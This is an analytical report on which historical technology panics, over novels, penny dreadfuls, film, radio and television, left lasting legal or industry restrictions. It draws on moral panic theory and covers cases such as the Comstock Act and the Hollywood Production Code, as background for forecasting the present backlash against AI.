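# Which technology panics left lasting restrictions, and which faded away

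## What is a technology panic, and when is a restriction lasting?

A technology panic is a rapid, widespread rise in public alarm about a new technology or medium. In the eighteenth century, critics of the novel warned that it could addict readers and lead them into recklessness and vice. In the twentieth, parents, doctors and legislators worried about film, radio, comic books, television and video games, and more recent alarm has centered on social media. Some of these alarms led to laws, regulators or industry rules that lasted for decades, while others left almost no binding rules. This record is a starting point for forecasting where the present backlash against artificial intelligence will lead, but using it requires clear definitions of a panic and a lasting restriction.

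### How a moral panic unfolds

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made "moral panic" a standard term in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of two British teenage groups, the Mods and the Rockers. The groups clashed at seaside resorts in the 1960s, and the reaction was far out of proportion to the scuffles. One newspaper editor called the incidents "without parallel in English history". Cohen drew a general sequence from that reaction. People come to see a condition, an episode or a group as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities work out new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, becomes less visible, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

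Cohen added that some panics are forgotten, except in folklore, while others change the law, social policy or even the way a society thinks of itself. His opening account does not explain why panics end so differently.

In *Moral Panic Analysis*, Chas Critcher (2008) identifies four groups in Cohen's model: the mass media; "moral entrepreneurs", who campaign to have something treated as a threat and controlled; the police, courts and politicians, who have the power to act; and the public. In the case of the Mods and Rockers, Parliament toughened a drugs bill it was already considering and passed a new law on criminal damage. Cohen thought these measures were as much a ritual as a solution to the problem.

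A second standard account is *Moral Panics* by Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), whose first edition appeared in 1994. Where Cohen described a process, these two sociologists gave a checklist of five criteria:

- **Concern.** Worry about some group's behaviour rises, and opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying register the rise.
- **Hostility.** People treat those they hold responsible as enemies of respectable society, or "folk devils" in Cohen's phrase.
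- **Consensus.** At least a minimum of agreement exists, across society or within some segment of it, that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportionality.** Public concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant.
- **Volatility.** The panic erupts suddenly and subsides just as fast, though the same issue may come back.

Critcher finds the two models compatible on most points but not on who decides the outcome. In Cohen's model, officials and legislators often help to build the panic they then respond to, and the media are sometimes the main force behind it. In Goode and Ben-Yehuda's model, the media mostly carry other people's claims, and the outcome depends on whether campaigners persuade the public. Cohen's model would therefore explain a lasting restriction by the state's role and what it stood to gain, while Goode and Ben-Yehuda's would explain it by how well the campaigners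 argued and organised.

Neither model was designed for technology panics. Critcher says researchers have mainly applied them to seven subjects: AIDS, child abuse, drugs, immigration, street crime, youth deviance and media violence. Only the last concerns a medium. The models fit technology panics loosely, especially because a folk devil is a person. In an alarm over novels or radio, the children who use them are usually seen as the victims, so people direct their hostility at publishers, broadcasters or the object itself.

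### What a panic leaves behind

The sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda divide the consequences of a panic into two kinds. An institutional legacy consists of the new laws, agencies, codes or professions that the panic produces. A normative transformation is a change in what people find acceptable, which doesn't require a new law. They hold that a panic always leaves an informal legacy and often an institutional one.

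Critcher, drawing on a 1990 study by the sociologist Joel Best, presents the American missing-children campaign as a classic normative transformation. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. This was the trigger event, the death or disclosure that campaigners and legislators cite as the reason to act. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished or were abducted in the United States each year. Congress passed a law in 1982 that set up a national system for recording missing persons, and another in 1984 that set up the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. From 1985 attention fell as journalists attacked the inflated figures. The institutions are easier to check than the change in norms. The laws did not depend on the figure that had helped win support for them, and the National Center still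 operates.

The example also shows that a panic can leave a solid institution behind without restricting what people feared, since a register and a clearing house don't forbid anything. The Mann Act of 1910, which is still law, is closer to a restriction. Congress passed it during a scare about gangs kidnapping young white women into prostitution, and it made it a crime to help or entice women across state lines for that purpose. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, nobody documented a single such kidnapping during the scare.

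The claim that panics *always* leave something behind is close to unfalsifiable when it covers informal effects, since some shift in attitudes can be found after almost any public row. *On the concept of moral panic*, by the sociologist David Garland (2008), gives examples at both extremes. The British alarm of the 1950s over the Teddy Boys, a youth group, left little trace, while the American panic over drugs drove the build-up of mass imprisonment. Garland also reports a historical argument that outcries over alcohol, drugs and the sex trade gave the United States a body of federal regulation that its ordinary politics, which were suspicious of government, could never have produced. That may well be true of vice, but finding out whether it holds for technologies requires counting the cases.

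### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben built a four-stage model of technology panics. The cycle is named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever.

1. *Panic creation.* A new medium takes up more and more of children's time. Adults tend to assume that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it; in a 1998 study that Orben cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. They connect the medium with some trouble that already worries them, as Americans connected television with youth violence.
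2. *Political outsourcing.* Politicians win attention by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, and a new gadget is a more comfortable target than inequality or health care cuts. They then hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. *Wheel reinvention.* The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they begin again with the crudest question, whether the medium harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children, which content, and whether the children's troubles affect their use of the medium as well as the other way round. Researchers raised the question of addiction over radio crime dramas in 1941 and were raising it again over social media in the 2010s.
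4. *No progress, new panic.* Evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy. Meanwhile the technology has worked its way into daily life, and control has become, in a phrase Orben takes from the technology theorist David Collingridge, "very difficult, expensive and slow". Then a newer technology appears and the worry moves on to it.

This helps explain why each generation has much the same argument about a different device, and why research so rarely settles it. It also explains how an alarm can end without anyone answering the question that started it. For example, people stopped worrying about radio once they had television to worry about.

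The cycle explains legislation much less well. Orben credits the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's work with helping to bring about restrictive comic-book legislation, but none of the four stages indicates when to expect such laws. If every panic follows the same course, the model cannot explain why some lead to much more regulation than others. The fourth stage does imply that campaigners have limited time to get a rule adopted, because pressure on legislators to deal with a technology drops when a newer one arrives. Once adopted, a rule needs no further alarm to stay in force, since repeal takes effort too.

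### Does "panic" mean the fear was excessive?

In ordinary speech, calling something a panic implies that the fear was excessive, and the sociological checklist builds the same judgement into the theory by making disproportion one of its five criteria. Critics have objected to this for decades. Critcher reports their complaint that the word makes people sound irrational when they may have had good reason to worry. Garland observes that "moral panic" is nearly always an outsider's label, which the people inside the episode would reject, and that sociologists rarely apply it to alarms they share. One of his examples is Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics and set out to debunk the alarm over child pornography on the internet, but concluded in a 2001 book that the problem was real and neglected.

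Defenders of the term reasonably reply that it does not imply the problem is imaginary. In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen conceded that "panic" was an unfortunate word but insisted that it means only that people have exaggerated the problem's size, either in itself or compared with more serious problems. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, used LSD as an example. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD a greater danger than the Vietnam War, while alcohol, which was doing well-established damage, provoked nothing comparable. Goode does not conclude that LSD was harmless. Goode's signs of disproportion include atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and talk of plagues and epidemics. Goode and Ben-Yehuda, in *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, likewise describe panics as episodes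 in which people exaggerate real threats.

These signs work fairly well for a drug with a medical literature, but less well for a technology that is five years old. Most of them are based on how people talk, and people can talk wildly about a danger that later proves to be real. When alarm peaks, there is often no settled measure of harm to compare it with.

In this report, a "technology panic" is any alarm about a technology that rose fast and spread widely, whether or not it was justified. Counting only excessive fears would require a verdict on the science before each case could be included, and it would exclude well-founded alarms. Those are plausibly the most likely to produce lasting rules, because a legislature has a reason to keep a rule that addresses a real hazard. Leaving them out would therefore tilt the sample towards panics that came to nothing. The early fear of recombinant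 DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, is included on the same terms as the fear of comic books.

### The 20-year test

A panic "faded" can mean that people stopped being alarmed, or that the restrictions they obtained died out. Alarm nearly always subsides, so we learn very little from the fact that it did. Cohen calls a permanent moral panic close to a contradiction in terms, because a panic is by definition temporary and burns itself out. A new law can even end the alarm. Critcher lists the "apparent or symbolic resolution" of a problem by legal measures as one cause of decline, along with the arrival of newer problems, a drop in the symptoms and the discrediting of the people who raised the alarm. People who are no longer alarmed may have forgotten the matter, or may think Parliament has dealt with it.

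A *lasting restriction* is a binding legal or industry-wide limit that is still in force 20 years after the alarm peaked. The 20-year cut-off is a convention, but a sensible one, because it is long enough for the original campaigners to move on, for public worry to shift to a newer technology and for courts to hear the obvious challenges. A rule that lapses in its thirtieth year still counts as lasting. It is too early to classify any alarm that peaked after 2006, including the one over social media.

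| Outcome after 20 years | What it means | Lasting restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced law | A statute or regulation binds people, and officials apply it | Yes |
| Dormant law | The law stays on the books, but officials hardly ever enforce it | On paper only |
| Industry code | An industry polices its own rules, usually to head off legislation | Yes, if it still binds the industry as a whole |
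| Law struck down or repealed | A court or legislature has removed the limit | No |
| Nothing | No binding limit followed | No |

Dormant laws technically meet the test for a lasting restriction, and a prosecutor could revive one, but they do little to restrict the technology, so it makes sense to count them separately. Dating a panic's peak takes some judgement because press coverage, polls and legislative hearings do not always peak in the same year. The same panic can also be classified differently in different countries, as the one over horror comics was, so each result applies only to a panic in a particular country.

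The test can show that a restriction followed an alarm and survived, but not that the alarm caused it. Garland warns against crediting panics with controls that a real problem would have brought about anyway, and cites child abuse, where the evidence would have prompted action once it became visible, with or without hysterical reporting.

In the United States, the courts largely account for the fourth row. A law that restricts speech because of its content must normally survive *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding test American courts apply. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most such laws fail. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, meaning sexual material that is patently offensive, appeals to prurient interest and lacks serious value, but this exception does not cover violence.

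Public support does not save a law that the courts strike down. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled for Gregory Johnson, whom Texas had prosecuted after demonstrators burned an American flag at a protest. In polls that Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite, 65% of respondents disagreed with the Court and 71% wanted a constitutional amendment to protect the flag. Congress passed the Flag Protection Act that same year, but the Court struck it down in 1990.

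## What law did the alarm over novels leave?

Novels became fashionable in the eighteenth century, and critics across Europe treated their popularity as a disease. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* recounts that they called it reading fever, reading rage or reading lust. Some blamed a spate of suicides on Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero shoots himself over a hopeless love, and the city council of Leipzig banned the book. The British Parliament never passed a law against novels, but it later passed one against obscene print, which magistrates eventually used against some novels. The United States passed a harsher obscenity law that is still being litigated.

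### Reading mania

British disapproval of novels was strongest between about 1770 and 1830. *'This Pestiferous Reading'* (Kelly, 1985) traces it through the magazines and moral tracts of the period. Critics worried most about young women. A book of 1792, *The Evils of Adultery and Prostitution*, described girls who read novels from morning to night and neglected work, health and exercise. Its author thought that novels made vice attractive, left readers unfit for any book that required thought, and helped to explain the number of prostitutes, adulteries and elopements. Critics also worried about men. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine told the supposedly true story of a young businessman bankrupted by his addiction to novels. Two weeks later a contributor compared heavy novel-reading with heavy drinking.

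Earlier historians had largely accepted the critics' explanation, that most novels of the time were immoral and badly written. Kelly thinks class explains more. The British novel descended from French and Restoration court fiction, and critics feared that it would spread aristocratic vices down the social scale. A one-act play of 1789 showed the wives, children and servants of honest tradesmen imitating the heroes of romances. In 1793 a letter to the *Gentleman's Magazine* complained that a tailor's daughter now talked of "swains and sentiments" like a lady. Either explanation fits the way the alarm ended. Walter Scott's hugely popular novels, conservative and full of history, persuaded many critics that fiction could be respectable and even useful.

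Vogorinčić (2008), in *The Novel-Reading Panic in 18th-Century in England*, argues that the reaction had every key element of a moral panic. One of those elements, volatility, is doubtful, because the complaints continued for sixty years rather than erupting and subsiding. The evidence also comes mainly from critics' published writing, and the public that read their warnings kept the libraries in business.

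The remedies were mostly guidance and needed no Act of Parliament. Critics recommended history, geography and scripture in place of fiction, and the novel's defenders tried to sort useful novels from trash. From 1795, the writer Hannah More published cheap moral tales to compete with the ballads and pamphlets that poor people bought.

Novels were expensive, and circulating libraries, which rented them out by the volume, bought most of each print run. This made the libraries a point of control where a government could restrict access to novels. Austria banned all lending libraries from 1799 to 1811, according to *I want more! The revolution in reading in the eighteenth century*, an online history of the Habsburg lands. The ban restricted how people got their novels, but it lasted well under 20 years.

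In Britain, the big Victorian libraries restricted novels themselves, and Horne, in *Power and Prejudice*, describes them as self-appointed censors. The largest, Mudie's, bought so many copies that a book could fail if Mudie's refused it. A new three-volume novel cost 31 shillings and sixpence, more than most workers earned in a week, so few readers would buy what Mudie's declined to lend. The system lasted about half a century, until the libraries turned against the three-volume format in 1894. It was the closest the British novel ever came to having an industry code, but it was not binding, and a publisher willing to sell cheap single volumes could ignore it.

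### Penny dreadfuls and dime novels

By then the worry had moved to cheaper print. From the 1830s London publishers sold serial stories in weekly parts at a penny each, and by the 1860s they were aiming many of them at working-class boys. In 1860 the New York firm Beadle began selling short adventure novels for ten cents. Earlier critics had feared that novels would lead daughters to elope. Critics of the British serials, which they called "penny dreadfuls", feared that boys would copy the highwaymen and burglars in them and might steal or kill.

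One trigger for this alarm came in 1895, when Robert Coombes, aged 13, stabbed his mother to death in east London and the police found a collection of penny dreadfuls in the house. The inquest jury asked Parliament to act against such literature, but Parliament did nothing. Rival publishers did more to change what boys read. The Religious Tract Society had launched the *Boy's Own Paper* in 1879, and from 1893 Alfred Harmsworth sold halfpenny adventure papers as a clean alternative, although critics soon complained that his papers were just as lurid.

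American legislators went further, and in the 1880s New York made it a crime to sell publications made up mainly of crime news or stories of "deeds of bloodshed, lust or crime". About twenty states had similar laws by 1948, when the Supreme Court struck down New York's as too vague in *Winters v. New York*, a case about a true-crime magazine. New York's law lasted about sixty years, so it passes the 20-year test, but it restricted one kind of story rather than novels in general.

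### The obscenity statutes

English judges had treated obscene publication as a crime since 1727, when they convicted the bookseller Edmund Curll over an erotic book set in a convent. A conviction punished the seller but did not remove the stock from sale. Lord Campbell, the Lord Chief Justice, set out to change that after he presided over the trial of two London dealers in 1857. He told the House of Lords that such material was a poison deadlier than arsenic and was now cheap enough for anyone to buy.

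The Obscene Publications Act of 1857 let magistrates issue warrants to search premises where obscene material was kept for sale, and order the destruction of what the police found. It created no new offence and did not define obscenity. Much of the initiative came from a private body, the Society for the Suppression of Vice, which had brought roughly 160 prosecutions in the 55 years before the Act and could now ask for raids as well. Campbell soon boasted that Holywell Street, the centre of the London trade, had surrendered.

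The missing definition of obscenity came in 1868, in *Regina v. Hicklin*. Henry Scott, a Protestant campaigner in Wolverhampton, had sold a pamphlet that quoted sexual questions Catholic priests supposedly put to women at confession. A lower court accepted that Scott meant to attack the Church and not to corrupt anyone, but Chief Justice Cockburn held that motive was no defence. His test was whether the material tended "to deprave and corrupt those whose minds are open to such immoral influences" and who might come across it. This meant the most impressionable likely reader set the standard for everybody. Judges in Britain and America later allowed prosecutors to rely on isolated passages and gave no weight to literary merit.

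The American statute came from Anthony Comstock, a New York dry-goods clerk and classic moral entrepreneur who had booksellers arrested before taking his campaign to Washington. The Comstock Act of 3 March 1873 made it a federal crime to mail obscene books and pictures, contraceptives, anything intended for abortion, or information on how to obtain them. The maximum sentence was ten years' hard labour. Comstock was appointed a special agent of the Post Office and enforced the Act in person for the next four decades, with the backing of the New York Society for the Suppression of Vice. In 1913 he claimed to have convicted enough people to fill a train of 61 coaches, or more than 3,600, which is about 90 a year. His count mixes state and federal charges, and many of the cases concerned photographs, advertisements and contraceptives.

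### Did the novel panic produce these laws?

The panic over the novel as a form faded. Nobody in Britain or the United States needed a licence to write, print or lend a novel, and criticism of novel-reading as such became a provincial taste in the 1820s. The underlying worry faded less and moved to cheaper formats, much as one would expect from Orben's cycle.

The panic over novels did little to bring about obscenity law. The offence was already decades old when the alarm reached its height, and Campbell's 1857 Act came a generation after the alarm had eased. Campbell was targeting the pornography trade. During the debates he produced a copy of *La Dame aux Camélias*, the younger Dumas's novel about a courtesan, and told the Lords that he disliked it but did not mean his bill to cover it, and that public opinion would have to deal with such books. Comstock did attack dime novels at length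 in *Traps for the Young* (1883), but that was ten years after Congress had passed the Comstock Act.

The alarm's influence is clearer in the judges' reasoning. Cockburn's impressionable reader closely resembles the girl bent over a novel in the tract of 1792, and once judges had adopted that reader as their standard, Campbell's assurance gave novels very little protection. Courts convicted Henry Vizetelly, an elderly London publisher, in 1888 and 1889 for selling English translations of Zola, and the second time he went to prison for three months. Magistrates used the 1857 Act to destroy D. H. Lawrence's *The Rainbow* in 1915 and Radclyffe Hall's *The Well of Loneliness*, a novel about a lesbian, in 1928. In 1921 a New York court fined two magazine editors who had printed part of James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The law therefore restricted particular novels for about a century, although the people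 who passed it were mostly concerned with something else.

### How the law let go of fiction

Courts began to retreat from *Hicklin* in 1933, in a case over *Ulysses*. The publisher Random House had arranged for customs officers to seize a copy so that it could contest the ban on importing the book. Judge John Woolsey read the whole novel and considered its effect on a person of average sexual instincts. He found parts of it disgusting but none of it likely to arouse, and allowed it to be imported. An appeals court agreed the next year. The case replaced the two harshest features of *Hicklin*, which were judging a book by isolated passages and by its effect on vulnerable readers, but only for the federal courts in that region.

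The Supreme Court made the change national in 1957. Samuel Roth, a New York bookseller, had gone to prison under the Comstock Act for mailing obscene material. The Court upheld his conviction and established the obscenity exception to the First Amendment, but it also narrowed what counted as obscene. Juries now had to decide whether the dominant theme of the work as a whole appealed to the prurient interest of an average person, by contemporary community standards. Earlier that year, in *Butler v. Michigan*, the Court had thrown out the conviction of a man who sold a novel that might corrupt the young. It held that Michigan could not limit adults to books fit for children, rejecting the argument critics had made about novels since the 1770s. In 1966 the Court cleared *Fanny Hill*, an erotic novel of 1748.

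Britain's Obscene Publications Act of 1959 repealed the 1857 Act and kept Cockburn's phrase "deprave and corrupt", but it required courts to consider the whole work and the people likely to read it. A publisher could also argue that publication was for the public good, and call experts to testify on literary merit.

Prosecutors tested the new Act on *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, Lawrence's novel about an affair between a baronet's wife and a gamekeeper. Penguin had printed 200,000 copies at three shillings and sixpence, cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. At the 1960 trial, prosecutor Mervyn Griffith-Jones asked the jurors whether they would wish their wives or servants to read it. The play of 1789 had shown nearly the same people being carried away by romances, but the question now sounded absurd. Penguin called 35 witnesses, the jury acquitted, and the book sold some three million copies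 within a few months. After another jury cleared a pornographic memoir in 1976, British prosecutors mostly stopped pursuing written works. The 1959 Act is still in force, and they have since used it mainly against images and video.

### The Comstock Act after fiction

Congress never repealed the Comstock Act. It lifted the ban on mailing contraceptives in 1971, but the Act still prohibits mailing obscene matter and anything "designed, adapted, or intended for producing abortion". Prosecutors were still using the obscenity clause in 2008, when a Florida jury convicted the pornographer Paul Little of mailing obscene videos. The abortion clauses have gone unenforced for decades, and journalists often mistakenly describe the whole Act that way (e.g. The Intercept, 2026).

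The abortion clauses are a dormant law. Appeals courts began to narrow them in the 1930s by reading the Comstock laws as covering only articles meant for unlawful use. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which established a constitutional right to abortion, then made them unenforceable in practice, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Justice Department Is Wrong* points out. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in June 2022, removing that obstacle to enforcement without a vote in Congress.

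A legal opinion has largely kept the clauses dormant since. In December 2022 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that mailing abortion drugs is legal unless the sender intends the recipient to use them unlawfully. The opinion, *Application of the Comstock Act to the Mailing of Prescription Drugs* (2022), relies on the courts' long-standing reading of the Act, which the office says Congress had ratified. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects that reading and argues that the Act should be read literally. A later administration can withdraw such an opinion without asking Congress.

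Opponents of abortion have invoked the Comstock Act in the courts and the executive branch. In October 2025, Louisiana sued the Food and Drug Administration over rules that let patients receive the abortion pill mifepristone by post, arguing partly that the rules violated the Act. An appeals court blocked the mailing in May 2026, but the Supreme Court let it resume two weeks later. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, relying on the Act to call the drug companies' business a "criminal enterprise", The Washington Times (2026) reported. When the appeals court heard the case in September, its judges seemed to doubt that Louisiana could sue, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone*.

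In August 2026, a coalition of anti-abortion groups urged Attorney General Todd Blanche to enforce the Act (Moseley-Morris, 2026, *Anti-abortion groups urge attorney general to halt mailing of abortion pills*). Blanche had already promised to review the 2022 opinion. In November, Raw Story's *'Categorically false'* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Law report that T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had proposed a memo in 2025 to reverse the opinion, and that Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, had told him to shelve it. Gaiser denies the story. If the report is accurate, the 1873 law stayed dormant because Blanche did not want a fight over abortion before the midterm elections.

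## Why did film, radio and television get standing controls?

Any willing printer or bookseller could get a novel to readers, but films reached the public through a limited number of distributors and cinemas, and each radio station needed its own frequency. Officials and campaigners could therefore apply pressure in a few places, and they won much tighter controls over film and broadcasting than they ever won over novels. Some of those points of control existed for reasons unrelated to morals.

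### Film censorship and the Mutual decision

Cheap storefront cinemas spread through American cities after 1905, and children made up much of the audience. From 1907 Chicago required a police permit for every film. On Christmas Eve 1908 the mayor of New York closed all the city's cinemas, though a court soon let them reopen. In 1913 Ohio created a board to review every film before cinemas could show it. The board could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character".

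The Mutual Film Corporation, a distributor, sued over Ohio's film censorship law. Its affidavits show why film was easy to control. Manufacturers sold prints to firms called exchanges, which rented them to one cinema after another until the prints wore out, so censors could check a film before it went into circulation. Mutual sold about 56 prints a week to exchanges in Ohio and argued that the censorship board could not keep up. In *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

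Justice Joseph McKenna, who wrote the opinion, conceded that films could educate and inform, but he called showing them "a business pure and simple", run for profit like a circus, and no part of the press. He thought their attractiveness made them more dangerous, especially as men, women and children watched them together. The Court was interpreting Ohio's free-speech guarantee, because it had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states, but its reasoning left films unprotected everywhere. By 1922 six states and many cities had censor boards.

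Film censorship in Britain grew out of fire safety law. Early film stock burned easily, so in 1909 Parliament let local councils license cinemas. Councils soon attached conditions unrelated to fire, and the courts allowed them to. Film companies set up the British Board of Film Censors in 1912 to avoid satisfying each council separately. Councils still license cinemas and can overrule the Board's age ratings.

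### How the Production Code got its force

American studios had the same problem with state and city boards, each of which could demand its own cuts. In 1922, after a run of Hollywood scandals, they formed a trade association under Will Hays, a former postmaster general, largely to keep more states from setting up boards. In 1930 the association adopted the Production Code, written by Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, and Martin Quigley, a Catholic who published a trade paper. Under the Code, films could not win sympathy for crime, explain criminal methods in detail, present adultery as justified or ridicule the clergy. It also banned any depiction of homosexuality or of sexual relationships between black and white people.

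For four years the Code had little effect. A studio that disliked a ruling could appeal to a panel of producers from other studios. The panel usually let the film through, because its members would need the same favour for their own films.

Meanwhile, a private foundation, the Payne Fund, was paying for research on young filmgoers. *Minds Made by the Movies*, a popular account from 1933, estimated that children went to the cinema about once a week and saw some 156 films a year, most of them about romance, sex and crime. The evidence of harm was much weaker. *Measuring the Influence of Motion-Picture Attendance on Conduct and Attitudes* compared children who went often with children who did not. It found about a hundred reliable differences, which it grouped into 37 tendencies, and the frequent filmgoers usually did worse. But the researchers could trace only four of the 37 directly to films,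 and they thought 24 partly reflected the kind of child who went to the cinema a lot.

The Catholic Church had more influence than the research. In 1934 its bishops organised the Legion of Decency, and millions pledged to stay away from films it condemned. The cardinal of Philadelphia told Catholics to avoid the cinema altogether. The Hays association gave in that summer. It abolished the producers' panel and put Joseph Breen, a Catholic journalist, in charge of a new office that reviewed scripts and finished films. Members agreed to pay a $25,000 fine if they released or showed a film without Breen's certificate.

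The fine mattered less than the big studios' stakes in cinemas. The five largest studios had interests in only about 17% of American cinemas, but those cinemas brought in about 45% of film rental income. In cities of more than 100,000 people, the studios had interests in at least 70% of the first-run cinemas, where new films opened and made most of their money. A producer could still make a film without a certificate but had little chance of earning back its cost.

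Breen's office could now change how stories ended. At a Senate hearing recorded in *Juvenile delinquency* (1955), a witness recalled *Angels with Dirty Faces* (1938), in which James Cagney plays a gangster whom boys idolise. The film-makers had Cagney go to the electric chair cringing and hysterical, so that children would not want to copy him.

### From the Code to ratings

The Code became harder to enforce in cinemas before its moral standards lost support. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the big studios in an antitrust case, and over the following decade they sold their cinemas. The new owners were free to show films without a Code certificate. In 1953 United Artists released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild sex comedy that Breen had rejected, and it made money.

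The Court also reversed *Mutual*. New York had withdrawn the licence for Roberto Rossellini's *The Miracle*, about a peasant woman who believes she is carrying a holy child, because it judged the film "sacrilegious". In *Burstyn v. Wilson* (1952) the Court unanimously sided with the distributor, Joseph Burstyn. It held that the First Amendment protects films and rejected McKenna's main argument, noting that publishers sell books and newspapers for profit too.

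The boards survived *Burstyn* because the Court struck down only one vague standard and left open whether a state could require licences under a clearer one. In 1961 it upheld Chicago's requirement that exhibitors submit films in advance. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) then obliged censors to go to court quickly and prove their case. This procedural requirement led most of the remaining state boards to close soon afterwards, although Maryland rewrote its law and kept its board until 1981.

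In November 1968 the studios replaced the Code, which had limited what everybody could watch, with age ratings that restricted only children. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had ruled that a state could forbid the sale of sexual material to minors even if adults had a right to buy it, and the studios feared a new round of local laws. Under the original ratings, children under 16 needed a parent or guardian to see a film rated R and could not see one rated X.

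The Code was in force for 34 years, so it easily passes the 20-year test. Comic-book publishers copied it in 1954, six years after the antitrust ruling that eventually made the original unenforceable.

### Radio licences came from interference

American radio licensing began because two stations broadcasting on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. A 1912 law, written with telegraphy in mind, required a licence from the secretary of commerce but gave the secretary very little power. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*, an appeals court held in 1923 that the secretary had to license every applicant who met the basic requirements, and another court held in 1926 that he could not attach conditions of his own. Stations were therefore free to choose their frequencies. More than 200 new stations went on the air in less than a year,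 according to Time's *QRX*, and listeners complained of bedlam.

Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927. The act created a Federal Radio Commission to assign stations their frequencies, power and hours, and limited broadcasting licences to three years. The commission could grant or renew a licence only if doing so served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1934 Congress moved these powers to a new body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which later licensed television as well.

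Section 29 of the 1927 Act denied the commission any power of censorship but also prohibited "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the air. The public-interest test made this conflict worse, since it is hard to decide whether a station serves the public without considering what it broadcasts. In 1930 the commission refused to renew the licence of John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who prescribed his own medicines to listeners he had never examined. An appeals court agreed in 1931 that judging a station by its past programmes was not censorship.

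The Supreme Court strengthened the FCC's position in 1943, in a case about contracts between stations and the national networks. NBC argued that the commission's rules violated its freedom of speech. The Court replied that there were not enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one, so the government had to choose among applicants and could set terms. Later regulators could therefore impose rules on broadcasters that would have failed strict scrutiny if applied to a newspaper.

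### The alarm over radio thrillers

Orben reports that Americans owned about 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had one, and children in those homes listened for one to three hours a day. Many of their favourites were crime and adventure serials, whose episodes often ended with the hero in mortal danger.

A group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, began one of the early campaigns. Time's *Mothers v. Curdlers* reports that they complained the programmes shattered nerves and taught bad grammar, and had both mothers and children rate them. The mothers preferred news and history. One child wrote, "I want a blood-curdling murder." The mothers rated *Little Orphan Annie*, one of the children's favourites, "Very Poor".

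Broadcasters could ignore mothers more easily than they could ignore the FCC. In the spring of 1935, Taishoff (1935) reported in *FCC to Cleanse Radio of Loose Practices* that the commission had cited about twenty stations over medical broadcasts. Its chairman, Anning Prall, told women's groups and the networks to imagine each programme arriving in a "composite American home", according to a later account in the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950). He then issued a public warning about children's programmes. *Radio Programs* (1935), an editorial in the Chicago newspaper Abendpost, praised him for not asking for a censorship law and pointed out that he didn't need one, because the FCC could decline to renew a licence.

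CBS announced new rules within weeks. It promised to have a child psychologist and a committee of advisers vet children's programmes, to stop glorifying gangsters, and to reject advertising for laxatives and deodorants. It also capped advertising at 15% of airtime before 6 p.m. and 10% after.

NBC adopted detailed rules in 1938, which Variety's *NBC Promulgates New Cliff-Hanger Rules; Soft Pedal Fear, Superstition* (1938) printed in full. Writers had to submit scripts three business days ahead. Children's serials could contain no torture, horror or kidnapping, and no episode could end in a way that left children in "undue morbid suspense". Characters' deaths had to take place away from the microphone. The network let sponsors with existing contracts keep gunfire in their programs for another season.

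The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's main trade association, adopted a code with similar language in 1939. According to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946), a pamphlet for soldiers, the code was voluntary, some stations did not belong to the association, and some members did not follow every provision.

All these concessions came before the best-known study of the subject, which the pediatrician Mary Preston published in 1941. She studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". According to Orben, Preston found that the heavier users were more nervous and fearful, had worse general health, and ate and slept less well.

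The study could not establish that the dramas were to blame. Preston compared children who already differed in their habits, and an anxious or sickly child might well spend more evenings listening to the radio. She also had no accepted test for addiction to a serial. If more than half of an ordinary group of children qualify as severe addicts, the threshold is probably too low. Other experts were calmer. *Chills and thrills* (1998), a review of magazines and journals from the 1930s and 1940s, found that a good deal of expert opinion relied on psychoanalytic ideas such as catharsis, the release of emotion through drama.

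The networks' rules did not get rid of thrillers or settle the dispute. *Therapeutic horror* (Krutnik, 2017) describes how the dispute revived after the Second World War, when the producers of *House of Mystery* worked with child experts on horror stories meant to be good for children. The alarm over radio led to promises that the networks could revise whenever they liked. The licensing system lasted, but it did not result from the alarm.

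### Television violence and the Surgeon General

Television repeated the pattern faster. The United States had seven television stations in 1946 and 418 commercial ones by May 1955, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Television and Juvenile Delinquency* (1956). In a 1954 Gallup poll that the committee cited, 70% of adults blamed teenage crime at least partly on crime programmes on television and radio. *Time* reported that a campaign group in Los Angeles had rated 31 of 67 children's programmes objectionable or worse, including *Superman* and the cowboy series *Hopalong Cassidy*.

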